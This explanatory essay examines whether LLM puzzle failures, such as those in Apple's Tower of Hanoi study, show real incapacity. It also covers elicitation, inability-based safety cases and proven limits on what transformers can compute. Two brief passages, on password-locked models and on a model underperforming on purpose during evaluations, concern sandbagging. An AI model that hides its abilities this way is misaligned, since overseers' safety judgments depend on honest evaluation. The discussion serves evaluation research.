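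In June 2025 a paper from Apple started the most thorough public argument so far about whether a failure belonged to the models or to the test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Checker Jumping asks the player to swap two rows of pieces along a line. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their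 own agent is also there. Blocks World asks the player to restack blocks in a given order. The group could make each puzzle longer without changing its rules. A program checked every move, and an answer with even one illegal move counted as a failure.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks. The models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. Near that point the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Adding a solution procedure to the prompt hardly helped. The paper concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". That is a much broader claim than saying that a handful of models from early 2025 fail at long puzzles.

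Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he says Claude Opus wrote. He correctly objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat for three, yet the scorer had counted these cases as failures. Apple's revised paper leaves them out, but also reports that most of its models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings. The scoring error therefore explains only the failures on the large puzzles.

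Lawsen's objection about output limits was less successful. In his first version he assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves at every step, which would have exhausted the token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. At about ten tokens a move, eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens, or 4 per cent of the limit, and even twelve disks fit. In the corrected version Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop early. He cites an output in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

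Some answers did stop early to save space, but Apple's reply shows that this can't be the main explanation. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first hundred of 1,023. A list cut short to save space would be correct up to the point where it stopped, but these lists contained errors long before they ended.

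Other critics blamed chance, because an LLM normally picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took the most probable token. The model collapsed at eight disks, where it had still solved 18 per cent with ordinary sampling, so random sampling did not cause the collapse.

Lawsen also changed the task by asking several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, rather than the full list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, although he ran too few trials to give a reliable score. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning, since programming textbooks use the Tower of Hanoi as a stock exercise and the models had probably seen the answer many times. Apple's group likens the use of programs to a student wanting to use software in an exam on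 integration by hand. Writing down a procedure and carrying it out are different tasks, so evidence that a model cannot do one does not show that it cannot do the other.

Apple's evidence that models cannot carry out a procedure is weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained a correct recursive method, but the Checker Jumping algorithm in the paper's appendix is a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't identify the right move, so there is no reason to expect it to help models much.

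### Moving one step at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Over ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which makes it hard to blame the output limit for the collapse at that size. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they had trouble with as few as four disks, mostly because they kept making legal moves that led in circles.

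The same group repeated River Crossing with solvable puzzles only, and Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can always cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so the model only has to repeat this routine for 197 trips. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. But it had little trouble with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat. Most of the models Apple tested had failed that kind of puzzle with three pairs, so the failure was evidently specific to particular models.

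The models may fail because they lose track of where the disks are. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the model made one move per tool call, and the software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models collapsed at fewer disks than before and went round in loops, so keeping track of the disks was not their only difficulty. However, the group ran each condition once and used the versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 that do not write a long chain of thought. Each prompt also contained all the earlier moves, which may have encouraged the model to repeat them.

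*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a different arrangement of single moves to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a long chain of thought. Each call contained only a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept calling the model until one move was three votes ahead of any other.

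People supplied the strategy and software did the bookkeeping, so this success doesn't refute a claim about what an LLM can do alone in one answer. It does show that a weak model could make the individual moves. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. In Apple's test the rate must have risen, because with eight disks the models made one error in 45 moves, and at that rate they would have failed half of the five-disk puzzles. The extra errors must then come from finding the strategy or from working through a long answer, but we can't tell which from this comparison.

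Researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL have since separated the two. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave the model the best strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so it only had to follow it. Isolating each move generally helped. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given move wrong in at most 8 per cent of attempts. In Checker Jumping, the model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, and taking a vote across repeated attempts does not correct those errors.

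These hard moves fit the description of a failure that belongs to the model, because the puzzle has a solution, the answer is short, the strategy is in the prompt, and the error recurs on repeated attempts. Yet different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the puzzle itself wasn't the obstacle. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini work out eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, it could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, compared with 11 when it saw each move in isolation.

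*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another, statistical explanation of the collapse. In its test, models had to give the first moves for ten disks, with the labels shuffled so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, along a curve that fits an accumulation of small random errors. The paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning, but the fit shows only that small errors would be enough to produce the curve, and a model that reasons badly could produce a similar one.

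No rerun on a model released in 2026 appears to have been published. The closest is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that covers nine puzzles and several models from 2025. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. The results section gives levels rather than numbers of disks, so readers can't compare its results with Apple's. It also counts an unfinished answer as a collapse, which again makes it unclear whether a model failed at the puzzle or reached its output limit.

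The preprint defines the point of collapse as the place where accuracy falls most steeply, but every falling curve has such a place. It also treats a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching, because it assumes that real reasoning would decline gradually. But a system that follows the correct method and gets one move in a thousand wrong would solve 88 per cent of seven-disk puzzles and only 2 per cent of twelve-disk ones, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

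The collapse at eight disks was therefore a real failure of the models Apple tested, under the conditions of that test. The experiments do not show whether larger models of the same kind would also fail, because nobody trained a series of models that differed only in size.

### How hard to look

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, repeated sampling and extra training to bring out what a model can do. Gwern argued for it in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), after watching critics give GPT-3 a poor prompt and blame the model for the answer. He wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

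Samuel Bowman, in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), similarly warns that failure on one instance of a task is poor evidence that a model lacks the skill, since asking the model to think step by step can turn failure into success on whole categories of problems. He is equally cautious about a single success, because the model may have memorised the example. The first half of Gwern's maxim therefore needs qualifying, because a correct sample could come from a skill or from one memorised answer.

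The second half, searching for a better prompt, causes more trouble if people never stop. Even after a thousand prompts have failed, the next might work, so no result could ever count as evidence that a model can't do the task. The search can also defeat its own purpose, because the best possible prompt for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle contains the solution and so doesn't test whether the model can find it.

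A tester can solve this problem by deciding in advance how many prompts to try, how much extra training to allow and which practice problems to use, and then running the final test once on fresh problems. The result is a claim about what the model can do with that much prompting and training. If the model can do the task after fifty extra training examples, it probably had most of the skill already, whereas if it needs a million, the training probably created the skill, though there is no sharp line between these cases.

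Testers can also check their methods on a model that they know has a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and a few good demonstrations were often enough. If a method passes this check, its failure to find an ability in another model is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. However, a deliberately locked ability may be easier to recover than one learned from scattered parts of a model's training.

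### Performance, competence and fair comparisons

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows how to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A person who knows how to multiply may still make multiplication mistakes when tired. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argues that the distinction also applies to machines, and that comparisons between people and machines should put both under similar constraints.

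Unequal test conditions can reverse the result of a comparison. Earlier studies had found that language models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Andrew Lampinen, a DeepMind researcher, noticed that the people had received instructions and practice but the models hadn't. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022), he put a few examples in the prompt, and a large model did better than the people had.

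Apple's puzzle paper reports no human scores. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and an unaided attempt would be a poor test of whether they understood the method. A fair comparison would give them notepaper, though, since the models had a chain of thought to work in.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), criticise the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. A test may make demands unrelated to the skill in question. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to the sentence and to an ungrammatical version. Asking the question also tests whether the model can talk about grammar, which is an additional skill.

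Defenders of a model can abuse this distinction by calling every error a lapse. Anyone who blames performance should therefore name the factor that interfered and a change that would remove it. For example, people's arithmetic slips mostly disappear when they have time and paper. In Apple's test, the output limit was a reasonable explanation for the failures until shorter answers didn't help.

Whether a failure belongs to the model also depends on what it means to have a capability. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this account, the model that stopped its list of moves to keep the answer short did not try to complete the list, so its answer is not evidence that it couldn't. A model that made an illegal move at step 40 while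 producing the full list tried and failed. The word "reliably" excludes a model that gets one answer in a hundred right by luck. People must still decide what counts as trying for a system with no obvious intentions, and how much extra training the account allows.

### Arguments that one model is safe because it is unable

Developers sometimes want to show that a model cannot do something. If it cannot help with a serious cyberattack, for example, a company can release it without special protection against that use. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline such an inability argument in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. The developer first describes how someone could do harm with the model. From these scenarios it derives proxy tasks, which are safer to test than a real attack, and specifies the test conditions, including the tools and the elicitation. The model's failures on the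 proxy tasks then support the conclusion that it lacks the dangerous ability.

A developer can argue that a model cannot help with an attack by showing that anyone who used it for the attack would need it to do certain proxy tasks, and that it cannot do them. If the proxy tasks are harder than the attack, or if attackers could manage with a different skill, then failure on those tasks proves little about whether the model could help. The developer must also be at least as good as an attacker at eliciting the model's abilities, and the model must not be underperforming on purpose.

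Since the conclusion covers one named model, the developer does not need a theory of what larger models will lack, but the conclusion does not extend to the next model. It can also stop holding for the same model if someone finds a better way to use it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation.

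In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model could do so. It put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was incapable, which makes sense when a mistaken claim could lead to many deaths.

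### How much one failure should change your mind

The effect of a failure on a reasonable person's opinion depends mainly on how likely a capable model would have been to fail the same test. Suppose that an incapable model always fails. If *p* is the probability of incapacity before the test, and *q* is the probability that a capable model fails it, then Bayes' rule gives:

*P(incapable, given the failure) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)*

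Someone might start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model cannot do a task, and assume that an incapable model would always fail the test. If the test is poor and a capable model would fail it 70 per cent of the time, a failure raises the probability of incapacity to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or 59 per cent. If the test is careful and a capable model would fail it only 10 per cent of the time, a failure raises the probability to 91 per cent. It is therefore worth checking the puzzles, the limits and the prompt before arguing about the architecture.

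Repeating a poor test helps only if its faults vary. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a model cannot do a task, and a capable model would fail the test 70 per cent of the time, one failure raises that chance to 59 per cent. Failures on five independent tests of this kind would raise it to 86 per cent. If all five tests share the same fault, such as an unsolvable puzzle, it stays at 59 per cent.

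A failed test is much weaker evidence about a whole class of models than about the model tested. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that some LLM will one day do a certain task and that none ever will, however large. Even if larger models will eventually succeed, today's might have a 95 per cent chance of failing because they are too small. Their failure then raises the probability that the whole class is incapable from 50 to only 51 per cent. Better prompts and fairer scoring barely change this figure, because the doubt is about models that nobody has built. To raise it much further, a sceptic needs a reason to think that those models would fail too, such as a proof about what a transformer of any size can compute.

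## Limits on what a transformer can compute

Computer scientists have proved several limits that apply to transformers of any size. The proofs concern expressivity, meaning what a network could compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training would find them. If no weights solve a problem, more data and better training can't help. These proofs are the strongest arguments that a class of models cannot do a task, because they can show this without relying on a record of failures.

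### Circuits of constant depth

Most of the proofs compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns a string of bits into a yes or a no. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and so the number of steps that must happen one after another. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey of this research, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that circuits are a good match because a transformer also works in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

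TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve at constant depth. Each circuit accepts inputs of one length only, so a solution is a family of circuits, one for every length *n*, with

*depth(n) ≤ k and size(n) ≤ n^c*

for constants *k* and *c* that do not depend on *n*. Longer inputs can have many more gates, but no more successive steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their own earlier proof that a transformer which answers at once can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and "logarithmic precision", which means that each number inside the network has at most some constant times log₂ *n* bits. For an input of a million tokens log₂ *n* is about 20, so the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers in real models fit the assumption. In simplified form, the argument goes like this:

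1. A function of *c* log₂ *n* bits has only *n^c* possible inputs. A circuit can store the answer to each of them, like a lookup table, with a few layers of gates and polynomial size.
2. Each position in the text holds a fixed number of these short numbers. To decide how much attention one position pays to another, the network computes a function of a few short numbers, so a lookup table can do it. There are *n*² pairs of positions, and the circuit handles them all side by side.
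3. Attention then adds up as many as *n* numbers. Threshold gates can do this in constant depth. The circuit connects a bit worth 8 to a gate eight times, a bit worth 4 four times, and so on, and it has one gate for each possible total, which checks whether the sum is at least that large. Because the numbers are short, the connections and the possible totals are both polynomial in number.
4. The remaining work at each position is again a function of a few short numbers.
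5. One transformer layer therefore needs some constant number of circuit layers, and *L* transformer layers need *L* times as many. Since *L* stays the same as the input grows, so does the depth of the circuit.

The weights play no part in this argument, so it holds for all of them.

### Which problems are outside

Nobody has proved that the problems in the table below are outside TC0. The proofs rely on conjectures that TC0 is smaller than certain larger classes. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth grows with log *n*. L contains those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with log *n*, and NL those it could solve with that much memory and lucky guesses. P contains everything that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Each class includes the one before it:

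*TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P*

| Problem | A transformer that answers at once cannot solve it at every length, unless |
|---|---|
| Tracking the state of any machine with finitely many states | TC0 = NC1 |
| Deciding whether one-way links lead from one point of a network to another | TC0 = NL |
| Working out the output of a given circuit | TC0 = P |

Each problem is complete for its class, so a TC0 solution to it would give TC0 solutions to every problem in the class. If TC0 equalled P, every efficient algorithm, however sequential, would have an equivalent that runs in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Few researchers believe this, but no one has disproved it in decades.

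Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, reach a similar list with a simpler argument. They point out that a program can compute a transformer's output with very little memory if it recalculates each intermediate value whenever it needs it. The problems transformers can solve are therefore in L, so transformers cannot solve a problem complete for NL or P if L is smaller than that class.

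### Five cups and a thousand shuffles

Suppose that five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of *n* shuffles, each of which says where every cup moves. The task is to say where the cups end up. In mathematical terms, this is the composition of *n* permutations of five objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer that answers at once can do it for every *n*. (With four cups the problem is inside TC0.)

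Applying the shuffles one at a time takes *n* steps. But two neighbouring shuffles can be merged into one without knowing where the cups are. If one swaps the first two cups and the next swaps the second and third places, together they send the first cup to third place, the second to first and the third to second. There are only 120 possible shuffles, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every merger. A network can merge all neighbouring pairs at the same time, then merge the results, until one shuffle is left. Each round roughly halves the number of shuffles, so 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

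Suppose that each round takes two transformer layers. Twenty layers are then enough for 1,000 shuffles, 40 for a million, and 80 for about a trillion. Every doubling of the list costs two more layers. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns one fixed network and all values of *n*. These two statements are easy to confuse:

*for every transformer, there is a length at which it fails*

*there is a length at which every transformer fails*

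The theorem supports the first claim, given the conjecture. Saying that scaling will never solve the task requires the second, which is false here. Whether a complete incapacity claim holds depends on the task family F. If F includes lists of unlimited length and the threshold T requires a correct answer to all of them, every model in the class fails. If F includes only lists of up to a million shuffles, a model with 40 suitable layers passes.

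Scaling helps with this problem only if it adds layers. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the number of layers doubled from 48 to 96, while the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. With the pairwise method, doubling the depth squares the number of shuffles a model can track, from about 17 million to 281 trillion. Both numbers are far beyond what would fit in any prompt these models could accept, so if either model lost track of the cups after twenty shuffles, the limit on depth would not explain why.

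### Writing down intermediate steps

A model with a chain of thought can use the obvious method. It writes down where the cups are after each shuffle, and then needs only the latest arrangement and the next shuffle to continue. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain of thought adds, depending on how its length grows with the input:

| Length of the chain, for an input of *n* tokens | What the model can compute |
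|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* steps | Only problems in L |
| About *n* steps | Anything that a finite-state machine can, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which log *n* steps would help. With about *n* steps, a model clearly gains a new ability, but it still can't do anything that would take an ordinary computer much more than *n*² steps. The last row is unusual because it gives both an upper and a lower limit.

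The proof of the lower limit shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token in the chain records which symbol the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. To read the current symbol, the network adds up the moves to get the machine's location, then searches for the last token that wrote there. Attention computes averages rather than sums, so the same location is represented by different numbers at different points in the text. The proof uses the network's normalisation step to cancel this difference. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation, so it does not show that every commercial model could do this exactly. The upper limits don't need these assumptions.

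If a sceptic's claim covers models with an unlimited chain of thought, almost all the limits that expressivity provides also apply to a laptop. Many scheduling and routing problems are probably outside P, but that makes them hard for any solver, including people. *Complexity No Bar to AI*, an essay on arguments of this type, adds that two agents bound by the same complexity limits can still perform very differently, because these limits ignore constant factors such as hardware speed.

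The amount of computation required is a better argument for the sceptic. A chain of *n*² steps is enough to decide whether links lead from one point of a network to another, but for an input of 10,000 tokens that means 100 million steps. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, a forum post, makes the point with a parable. On another Earth, companies sell machines that sort lists by insertion, a correct but slow method whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. Sceptics keep naming lengths that they say the machines can't handle, and they are wrong each time because the method works at any length. They would be right to say that it takes too much computation and that a better algorithm exists.

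A developer also cannot always replace one long chain of thought with many short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study the problem of deciding which of two points a starting point is connected to. If L is not inside TC0, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than random guessing, while a single chain of polynomial length can always get the answer. This is because a threshold circuit can run all the short chains in parallel and count the votes, so the whole procedure stays in TC0. They also analyse a simplified model in which each step of the chain looks up the neighbours of one point. If the points lie on two separate paths of 100 links, 99 lookups are enough, but with 49 or fewer the model can only guess. Repeated sampling is therefore a poor way to elicit an ability that depends on many successive steps.

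### Loops and padding

Developers can also add successive steps without adding text, by running the same block of layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that the number of loops a task needs is related to the depth of a circuit that solves it, while the number of chain-of-thought steps is related to the circuit's size. Merging 1,000 shuffles of the five cups takes 999 mergers but only ten rounds, so a looped network needs about ten loops where a chain of thought needs about a thousand steps. Chain of thought has a different advantage, which is that a model that picks its tokens at random can estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

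Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which give the network more room to work in parallel. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked as well as a readable chain of thought. However, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with padding alone stays inside TC0. Dots can help with problems that have a parallel solution, but they do not add successive steps, because the network processes them all at once.

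Svete and colleagues also prove the converse, that transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomially many blanks can express everything in TC0. With about log *n* loops as well, they can solve exactly the problems in TC1, where circuit depth may grow with log *n*. TC1 includes the five cups and the problem of one-way links. Making the layers wider or the numbers more precise than log *n* bits does not enlarge either class. The results therefore identify depth as the kind of scale that matters.

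A model class includes every size, so a transformer with more layers is still in the same class. A looped transformer is arguably in a new class because its architecture is different.

### Looking up a fact about a fact

Another line of proof needs no conjectures, but it applies to smaller networks. Suppose that a prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people and the profession of each mother, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. To answer, a model has to compose two functions, *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* gives a person's mother and *f* gives her profession. Peng and colleagues prove that one layer of a transformer cannot do this reliably if

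*n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p*

where *H* is the number of attention heads (parts of a layer that each gather information separately), *d* is how many numbers each head passes on, and *p* is the number of bits in each.

The proof uses a thought experiment with three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him who John's mother is, but Faye doesn't know whose profession he needs, so she has to send her whole list, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. In a transformer layer, the last token of the question is in Xavier's position. Each head gives it a weighted average of the other tokens, and Faye's tokens contribute *d* numbers to the numerator of that average and one to the denominator. With *H* heads and *p* bits per number, her message is *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits.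 If that is less than *n* log₂ *n*, at least two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell them apart.

A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads that pass on 128 numbers each. With 16-bit numbers, the right-hand side is 96 × 129 × 16, or 198,144 bits, and *n* log₂ *n* exceeds this once *n* reaches about 14,350. The prompt would then contain more than 28,000 sentences, but GPT-3 accepted only 2,048 tokens. Some newer models accept a million tokens, so the bound could matter for a layer of the same size in one of them. But the guaranteed error starts small, is about 10 per cent with 20,000 people on each list, and never exceeds a third.

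The result is also less specific to composition than it seems. Peng and colleagues note that the same proof works for a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. Language models routinely answer such questions because they have more than one layer. If each fact takes up one token, two layers are enough to find the mother's profession, since the first can look up her name and the second can use it to look up her profession.

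Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the bound to *L* layers. Their task is a chain of *L* lookups, and the prompt gives the functions in reverse order. Since each token in an LLM can use only earlier tokens, those that describe the last function cannot know which of its values will matter. A transformer with *L* layers fails at this whenever

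*Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))*

Here *n* is the length of the prompt. This was the first such limit for several layers that did not depend on an unproved conjecture, but the exponent shrinks extremely fast as layers are added. With GPT-3's dimensions, *Hdp* is 196,608, so the condition holds for one layer only if the prompt has about 10^85 tokens, and for two layers only if it has about 10^1355. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Chen and colleagues also show that a small network with *L* + 1 layers can do the task, as can a single layer with *L* steps of chain of thought. Their theorem is evidence that width is a poor substitute for depth or written steps, but it doesn't explain any mistake that a current model makes.

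### The argument from the cost of a forward pass

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes a simpler argument, which has had far more press coverage than any of these theorems. For an input of *N* tokens, a forward pass takes about *N*²*d* operations, where *d* is the width of the network, however hard the question is. They report that a small Llama model used 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. A model can't carry out a task that requires more operations than it performs. They conclude that whenever a prompt of length *N* contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, with *n* smaller than *N*, an LLM or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

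The premise is right for a single forward pass, but the theorem does not follow from it. If *n* is 10 and *N* is 100, then *n*³ is 1,000 and *N*² is 10,000, so the model has more operations than the task needs. One of the paper's own examples has this problem. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications, but the prompt has to state 2*n*² numbers, so *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³.

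In other examples, the paper confuses the number of steps one method takes with the number the task requires. The number of strings of length *k* that can be made from *n* tokens is *n^k*, which can be calculated without listing them. The paper says that a model cannot find this number because listing the strings takes *n^k* steps. Similarly, a standard algorithm from the 1960s takes about 400 million steps to check whether a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest, but the paper assumes that the check requires comparing all 6 × 10^16 routes. For large numbers of cities, the problem is probably intractable, but if so, people and ordinary software can't solve every case either.

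The more general reply is that a model runs a forward pass for every token it writes. The Llama model's 109 billion operations come to about 6.4 billion for each token of the prompt, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 64 trillion. A response has no fixed amount of computation because its length varies, but The Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* retells the argument as a limit on the computation in each response.

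Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply and give two reasons for doubting it, which they describe as intuitive and leave for later work. The first is that a single step of the reasoning may be too complex for a forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation shows that it need not be, since any computation can be split into the tiny steps of a Turing machine. The second is that developers allow far fewer tokens than many complex tasks would require. That is true of some tasks under current token budgets, but it stops being true when the budgets grow. They cite Apple's test, in which the models' performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed, but the collapse came long before the models ran out of tokens.

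The paper's definition of hallucination also makes the theorem harder to test, because it includes correct answers that the model reached by a wrong procedure. It is also unclear which class of systems the theorem limits. The theorem covers agents, which call a model many times and often run programs, yet the paper acknowledges that several LLMs together can do more than one. Vishal Sikka told Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", as quoted in Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The remaining claim is that a model cannot do more arithmetic in one forward pass than that pass contains.

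### From a bound to a claim of incapacity

For transformers that answer at once, the TC0 theorem meets the lack condition better than any other theory, because it covers every setting of the weights. It is harder to show that a task needs computing power beyond TC0. This is true only if the task includes arbitrarily long inputs and, for most problems, only if the model must get every input right. A model could be wrong on a few rare inputs and still score 95 per cent. The five cups problem is an exception, because anyone can disguise a difficult list of shuffles as a random one by inserting random shuffles and undoing them. A network that handled most random lists could therefore be used to handle every list.

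These theories usually fail to explain what causes the errors transformers make in practice. For example, Peng and colleagues think their memory theorem explains much of why transformers do badly at multiplying long numbers, among other tasks. They reason that multiplication is a special case of circuit evaluation, which is complete for P. But a special case can be much easier than the general problem, and multiplication is in TC0, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transformers to fail at it. They also cite wrong answers to questions about family relations, but these questions are much too short for either of their bounds to apply.

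A bound with realistic numbers would be more useful to a sceptic. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, claims to prove a limit on the number of reasoning steps beyond which no training improves accuracy. The limit is computed from a model's layer count and width, and is between 19 and 31 steps for the twelve architectures in the thesis. Even if the proof is right, a limit that depends on layers and width applies only to a particular model, and a developer could presumably raise it by building a larger one. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the proof that a transformer can simulate a computer for as many steps as its chain of thought allows, unless Guo's assumptions exclude the idealised networks in that proof.

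An upper bound on a class does not guarantee that the class can do everything below the bound. Multiplication is in TC0, and by the result on padding, some transformer with enough blank tokens can do it perfectly, but this means only that suitable weights exist. Training has to find them by adjusting billions of numbers, using examples that a shortcut may fit equally well. Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is simpler still because a threshold circuit can solve it by counting, yet transformers often fail to learn it.

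## Limits on what training can find

Weights that solve a problem are useless if training never reaches them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps meant to reduce the error. This is like walking downhill in a landscape where each point is one setting of the weights and the height is the error. The best setting may lie at the bottom of a hole so narrow that no slope around it leads in. Or several settings may fit the training examples equally well, and training may end at one that gets everything else wrong. This happened with the small network that copied odd numbers by always writing a 1 in the last place.

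A claim about learnability, meaning what training finds in practice, applies to a network together with its training method and data. Such claims are easier to support than claims about expressivity, because researchers can observe training fail. They are also easier to get around, because they don't cover the same network trained with a new method.

### Parity

Parity is hard to learn because every bit matters. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if someone flipped them one at a time. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2^*n* strings of *n* bits:

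*as_n(f) = (1/2^n) × (sum over all strings x of the number of single flips that change f(x))*

With three bits, we can compare parity with majority, the question of whether more than half of the bits are 1s:

| String | Flips that change the parity | Flips that change the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 2 |
| Average over all eight | 3 | 1.5 |

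In 001, for example, flipping either 0 produces a majority of 1s, but flipping the 1 doesn't change the majority. The gap widens with length, because the average sensitivity of parity is always *n*, while that of majority grows only with the square root of *n*. For 101 bits, the average sensitivities are 101 and about 8.

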